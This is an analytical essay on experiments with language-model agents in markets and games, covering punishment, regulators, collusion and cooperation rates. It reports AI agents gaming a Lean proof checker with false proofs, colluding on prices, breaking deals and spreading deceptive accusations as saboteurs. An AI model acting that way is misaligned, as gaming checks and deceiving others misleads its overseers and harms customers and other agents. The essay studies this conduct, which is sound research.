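*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight arrangements in a barter market, of which voluntary punishment did worst. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and benefit only from consuming the other two, so they have to trade. An agent can cheat by taking a trading partner's goods and delivering nothing. The prompt tells agents they have no obligation to cooperate and that their only goal is to maximise their own benefit.

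All the agents could send messages. In one version, any agent could also pay 1 unit to take 3 from another. Everyone heard about the sanction, but the target didn't learn who had imposed it. In another version, a program watched for cheating and for agents that produced or traded too little, and then warned, fined and finally suspended them. After round 50, scripted agents that always cheat joined the market in stages, until there were 16 of them. These are the average benefits to the original agents:

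| Arrangement | Who acts against cheating | Rounds 1–50, no scripted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 scripted cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A program that carries out both sides of the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Any agent, by cutting off a cheat | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Nobody | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
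| Contracts | A program, if both agents have signed | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | Nobody | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An adjudicator, if an agent pays to complain | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Voluntary sanctions | Any agent, at its own expense | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the last row to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave others to pay for sanctions, but this can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had paid for sanctions, the market should have done about as well as the one with messages only. It earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats arrived.

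Too much punishment would fit the figures better. Each unit spent on a sanction destroys 4 units in total, so average spending of about 0.65 units per agent per round would account for the whole early loss. The option to punish may also have discouraged trade. Counting the sanctions would help to settle this, as would running a version in which targets learned who had punished them. Without that version, the result doesn't show whether anonymity mattered.

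The scripted cheats also put punishment at a disadvantage, because fines cannot change the behaviour of a program that always cheats. Suspending such agents, avoiding them or using a mediator can still work. Neither side can cheat when both hand a trade to the mediator, and agents used this option for 57.8% of trades.

Agents broke 21.3% of the signed contracts that came due, even though they knew they would have to pay the victim 6 units for doing so, twice the value of one traded good. This figure may include contracts with the scripted cheats, so it isn't a reliable measure of how often ordinary agents broke contracts.

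Each arrangement had only one run, so the smaller differences are hard to trust. The regulator's market earned 6.5% more than the one with messages only. In a later test of mediation, replacing the scripted cheats with agents told to sabotage the market raised the original agents' benefit by 14%. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs accidentally helped by trading more, but the increase could also be ordinary variation between runs.

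The most effective saboteurs spread accusations that nobody could check. They mentioned a real trade and then claimed that one of the partners was saving its best offers for someone else. Other agents could look up whether the trade had happened, but not why. The saboteurs also flooded the market with bad offers, and together the two tactics lowered the original agents' benefit by 13.3%. If agents could punish each other based on such accusations, the saboteurs' work would be easier.

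### Written rules and enforced rules against collusion

The regulator in this marketplace is adapted from *Institutional AI*, where a similar program tries to stop two firms from colluding. Each firm makes products A and B. One makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The price of a product falls by 50 cents for every extra unit that reaches the market. The firms can't talk, but each sees past prices and quantities, and they can collude by leaving one product to each other:

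| | Units of the cheaper product per firm | Units of the other product per firm | Price | Profit per firm each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Firms divide the market | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |

This is a social dilemma for the firms. If one starts selling the other's product while the other sticks to the arrangement, it gains $200 and costs its rival $600. Customers are better off when firms break the arrangement. A cartel whose members punish each other for competing would be an example of the "Anything Else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's article, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

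The experiment compared firms under no rules, under a written rule, and under a rule that a program enforced. The written rule prohibited collusion, including dividing up products, and warned that someone might be monitoring, but nothing happened to firms that broke it. In the enforced version, the program checked the market every round and could warn a firm, fine it or suspend it. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. Each version had 90 runs, divided among three models and the three possible pairs of them:

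| | No rules | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written rule made little difference on average, and its effect varied between models. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok 4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for all three models and all three pairs.

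The program also carried out its threats, unlike the managers with no recorded punishments in the Hierarchical Game. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs. The lowest fine would take $630 from a firm earning $1,800, while that firm would gain only $356 a round from dividing the market, so a 57% chance of this fine would make collusion unprofitable.

However, the enforced version changed more than the penalties. Each round, the program sent a firm a notice stating whether it was under review, how its rival stood and that it could recover by diversifying its products. Firms under the written rule received the same fixed text every time. Sending the full notices without collecting fines would show how much of the improvement came from feedback. The researchers also used pilot runs to choose the fines but describe no similar effort to improve the written rule.

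The collusion score can miss collusion too. It measures how far firms specialise, which is exactly what the advice to diversify addresses. If each firm makes 30 units of both products, the price is $70, as under full collusion, and each firm earns $1,500, but the score is 0. The program also checks for firms whose output stays too similar, so it might detect them, but the market would still count as competitive under the published score.

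It's unclear how much the firms gained by colluding. Dividing a whole run's profit by what competing firms would earn in one round reproduces all three of the paper's published figures for excess profit, so this appears to be how they were calculated. Two competing firms would earn about $72,200 in 25 rounds and $86,700 in 30. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, and if they lasted more than 27, the firms without rules earned less than they would have by competing. Those firms might have specialised but produced so much that prices stayed low. The evidence that enforcement reduced specialisation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protected customers.

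### Broken price agreements

Agents also make explicit price agreements, and breaking one can help customers. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run competing vending machines in a simulation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines for a simulated year in a recent test and could email each other under pseudonyms.

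Three agents were each buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The Hierarchical Game's 25% threshold would not detect such a small breach, although undercutting by one cent may be enough to attract customers.

Models differ in their willingness to make these deals. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs' post on an earlier test, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in five runs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 described one of its proposals as "technically collusion" and went ahead anyway, so recognising that something is wrong doesn't necessarily stop a model from doing it.

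### Reporting without the power to punish

A written rule against cheating failed in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents. The agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit. Only the automated checker enforced the rule.

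In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. One agent then found a way to get false proofs past the checker, and the library made its method available to everyone. According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, the cheat spread over about 27 minutes and agents used it to claim all 34 remaining problems. The agents divided as follows:

| What the agents did | Share |
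|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Reported or opposed the cheating | 24% |
| Never learned about the cheat | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 opposed it. That proportion is surprisingly high, since nobody had told them to report cheating and they apparently gained nothing by opposing it. But it doesn't show what the other 62 agents would have done if they had known. DeepMind describes a single run, which it had set up to study collaboration, so another group might divide quite differently.

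The incentives favoured cheating. An accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so an honest agent could lose its problem to a false proof while still working on a valid one. Some agents that had competed honestly changed their minds when they saw the checker accept false proofs, and began to treat anything it accepted as within the rules. In deterrence terms, they had learned that the chance of punishment was close to zero, despite what the prompt said.

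Other agents reacted to the same discovery by monitoring more closely. One agent lost a difficult problem, found the cheat in the library, warned others and filed bug reports, then refused to work until someone restored the system's integrity. Another confirmed that false proofs could pass, posted a public warning and filed a report before leaving the simulation. Several agents proposed better checks, and some argued that cheats should lose their credit and the problems be reopened.

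Kumari explains that agents couldn't remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty, and that nobody was reading the reports as they came in. Every remaining problem went to a cheat, even though far more agents reported the cheating than took part in it.

DeepMind's researchers recommend keeping communication between agents but making it structured and monitored. They didn't test whether reporting works better when someone acts on the reports. An experimenter could repeat the run with a rule that a report freezes the disputed problem until an independent program has rechecked the proof. False reports got honest agents removed on the platform Ye and Steinhardt studied, but under this rule they would only cause delays. Mathematics suits this kind of enforcement unusually well because a second checker can test a proof without judging anyone's motives.

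## Whether the results hold across models, prompts and repeated runs

A model can behave very differently in two very similar games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 single rounds of this game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested the same model in ten cooperation games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and it cooperated in 8.3% of rounds.

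The repeated rounds in Affonso's games don't explain why Gemini cooperated less there, because it cooperated in only 13% of first rounds. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more in Affonso's games, in 31% of rounds compared with 3% of Li and Shirado's trials. Gemini was therefore more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3 in Li and Shirado's study but less cooperative in Affonso's.

### Differences between models

Affonso put 25 models from seven developers through 38 games, about 52,000 plays in all. The models scored similarly in auctions and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Neighbouring versions from one developer often differed a lot:

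| Earlier version | Cooperation | Later version | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% |

Defection rose from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini. A company switching from the older model to the newer one would notice the change, but it is much smaller than the 33-fold increase Affonso warns of.

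Some of the gaps between large and small models come from the study's design. The smaller models played each other as well as scripted opponents, while the nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, meeting each one once per game. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of rounds, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50%. Both models mostly cooperated when their opponents did. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did, the gap between them would shrink from about 32 points to about 17. This correction may be too large, because some scripted opponents copy the other player's moves, so a cooperative model makes them more cooperative.

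The experiments on punishment mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. Teo used Qwen 2.5, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1, all from 2024. The newest model in the Hierarchical Game was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Models from early 2026 played one of Affonso's 38 games in which an observer can pay to fine an ungenerous player, but Affonso doesn't report how often they punished. Results can change by 20 or 30 points between neighbouring versions of a model, so those from 2024 are a weak basis for predicting what newer models would do.

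A model's ranking can also vary widely between games. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but it cooperated in only 20% of the rounds in Affonso's study.

### Reasoning before the answer

Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developer, with 100 trials of each game. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the ordinary model:

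| Models | Contributed to a public good | Share of points given to a stranger | Punished a partner who gave them nothing | Punished someone who took from another player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Thinking | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
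| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% | Fell | Rose |

Reasoning reduced giving in every model family, but its effect on punishment was mixed. GPT-4o almost always punished when someone else was the victim but rarely when it was the victim itself, so it is hard to call the model either strict or lenient.

Option A always came first in the prompts and always meant cooperating or punishing, which could explain some of these numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials across the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the two punishment games with options. It may have been both cooperative and willing to punish, or it may have tended to pick the first option. Affonso shuffled the labels and their order, which might help explain why Gemini looked so much less cooperative in that study. The effect of reasoning on giving doesn't depend on the order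 of the options, because it also appeared when models named a number of points to give a stranger.

Li and Shirado also prompted the same model, GPT-4o, to reason before giving its final answer. When they asked it to write out 15 steps first, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%.

Affonso found much smaller differences between reasoning and ordinary models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds and its thinking version in 39.3%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. One likely reason is that Affonso's ordinary models often wrote an explanation along with their choice, so they may have been reasoning too. The Hierarchical Game requires every agent to fill in a field for its thinking, so its results may not apply to models that answer immediately.

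### Wording and stated goals

According to Seyedin and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari found that the structure of a two-player game affected models' choices more than the story around it. Teo found that the effect of the story can depend on the size of the model. One version of Teo's prompt described the public goods game as a competition, called the other players rivals and told agents to maximize their own earnings. Averaged across model sizes, this made no significant difference. But small models opened with higher contributions under this description than under a cooperative one, while larger models gave less.

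Teo thinks only the larger models understood the description. The competitive version changed both the story and the goal, so the result can't isolate the effect of the goal.

None of the twelve experiments with the Hierarchical Game varies the instruction that agents maximise their own earnings. Removing it would be an easy test. If agents then kept their promises under anonymous punishment, the instruction would be at least part of the reason they broke them in the original experiments. Affonso planned to vary goals, cover stories and personalities but did not do so at scale.

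Results can depend on how many bits the software uses to store each model parameter. In a guessing game where the winner comes closest to two thirds of the average guess, people guess about 37 on average, while the textbook solution is 0. Teo's 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 with 4 bits per parameter and about 44.5 with 8. A researcher who tested only the 4-bit version might have credited the model with sophisticated reasoning. In the public goods game, the number of bits had no systematic effect.

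### Answers learned from the literature

The text used to train language models probably includes textbooks and articles about Fehr and Gächter's experiments. A prompt describing a game with 20 tokens, a multiplier of 1.6 and fines that remove three tokens for each one spent closely resembles those descriptions. A model could therefore contribute more once punishment is possible because people usually do so in such texts, without weighing the fine at all. The experiment would then appear to replicate a human result when the model was partly repeating it from its training text.

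The same could happen with anonymity. Stories and studies often link a lack of accountability with dishonesty, so an agent told that nobody will learn who punished whom may act out that pattern.

Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that their public goods game would repeat, or for how long, because the models might have read that cooperation is a good strategy in repeated games. Teo claims more broadly that agents recognise the type of game and retrieve a level of play that goes with it, instead of working out what to do.

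Simple recall doesn't fit Teo's own results very well, though, because the agents failed to reproduce the two best-known findings about people, that contributions fall without punishment and rise with it. Larger models may remember the literature better, but recall could lead them to either of two answers, since theory predicts that players will contribute nothing and real people start at about half.

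An experimenter could separate recall from calculation by keeping the game's familiar wording but reversing the incentive. With five players and a multiplier of 6, each token returns 1.2 tokens to the player who contributed it, so even a selfish player should give everything. A model that was told to maximise its earnings but contributed nothing, on the stated grounds that free-riding earns more, would be recalling the usual answer instead of calculating.

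### Whether agents respond to consequences

Fines can deter only agents that adjust their behaviour to the likely consequences. Teo doubts that agents do this from round to round. In groups without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 at every model size. Teo concludes that each agent picks a contribution level and keeps to it.

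However, the line could also be flat because the agents are identical copies and nothing in the group prompts them to change. When Teo told the 32B model what the others would give, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each one-token rise in their average contribution, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who match others' contributions. Suppose four copies each give 5 tokens plus half of the others' average. If they all start at 10, they will all give 10 forever, although each is reacting to the others. If a scripted free-rider replaces one of them, the other three drop to about 8.3 in the next round.

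Teo's results on game length are harder to explain away. The 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt specified an 80% chance of another round than when it specified ten rounds. This agrees with theory, since under Teo's payoffs selfish players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%. But when the prompt identified a round as the last, the model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings.

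Some of Affonso's models did react to the last round, and very sharply. All of the figures below are percentages of decisions:

| Model | Cooperated in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
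| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

People cooperate in about 10–20% of last rounds, according to Affonso. Teo suggests that larger models can reason backwards from the end of the game but Qwen 2.5 can't. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 is a frontier model and cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before. Affonso thinks such models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not be inclined to reason backwards.

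These differences should affect how well punishment works, so an average over the three models would not describe any of them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated while its opponent could still retaliate and stopped once the opponent could not, so fines should deter it. Claude Opus 4.6 needs less deterrence. GPT-5 Nano hardly reacted to anything its opponents did, although a fine large enough to make free-riding unprofitable within a single round might still change its behaviour.

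### How many games are enough

Because agents in the same game influence each other, an experimenter should usually treat the whole game as one observation. Suppose a group's mean contribution varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 3 tokens. An experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting differences of these sizes between two versions:

| Games of each version | Difference in mean contribution |
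|---|---|
| 2 | More than 15 tokens |
| 5 | About 6 tokens |
| 10 | About 4 tokens |
| 36 | About 2 tokens |
| 100 | About 1.2 tokens |

Seyedin and colleagues ran two to five games of each version, which helps explain why their repeated baselines disagreed so much. Li and Shirado ran their repeated game 100 times for each mix of models. Cost is seldom a good reason to stop at five games. Affonso's whole study cost about $1,950, and a game with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 15 cents on average. A Hierarchical Game costs more because it needs many more replies and longer prompts, but it is still cheap compared with paying human participants.

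Running more games with one model and one prompt reduces chance variation only for that combination. A claim about language models in general needs tests on many models, and models from one developer may provide less evidence than the same number from different developers, since Affonso's four frontier Claude models cooperated within 2.5 points of each other. In the anonymity experiment, five models broke promises more often under anonymous than transparent punishment, and the sixth broke them equally rarely under both. If visibility made no difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about once in 16 tries, so the result is suggestive but far weaker than one might expect from the hundreds of messages.

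Studies need to sample prompt wordings as well as models. Ten games with each of twelve models under each of five wordings would take 600 games per condition, and would support a general claim much better than 600 games with one model and one prompt.

### Whether agents have to resemble people

Copies of one model lack the mix of dispositions found in a human group. In Teo's study, the copies tended to cluster around one way of playing, and raising the temperature widened the cluster without adding new types of player. Pooling models with different settings raised the spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179 on Teo's scale, closer to the human value of 0.200.

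The tokens also differ in that Fehr and Gächter's students took home real money, while an agent loses nothing outside the game when its total falls. The numbers can still influence an agent's choices. Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated more after they raised its starting points. But a fine of 15 tokens for an agent can't be converted into an equivalent fine in francs for a student.

Affonso's study treats the models as economic agents in their own right, which suggests a reply to these objections. Companies already use models to buy goods and negotiate, so how the models behave matters whether or not it resembles human behaviour. On this view, even identical copies are realistic, since a company may run thousands of them.

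Treating deployed agents as the population of interest is a good answer to the complaint that agents aren't people, but it makes the choice of model and prompt more important. Experimenters then have to sample from the model versions, instructions and tasks that companies use. A company that wants to know whether anonymous fines would make its purchasing agents dishonest should test its own model with its own prompt, and test again whenever either changes.
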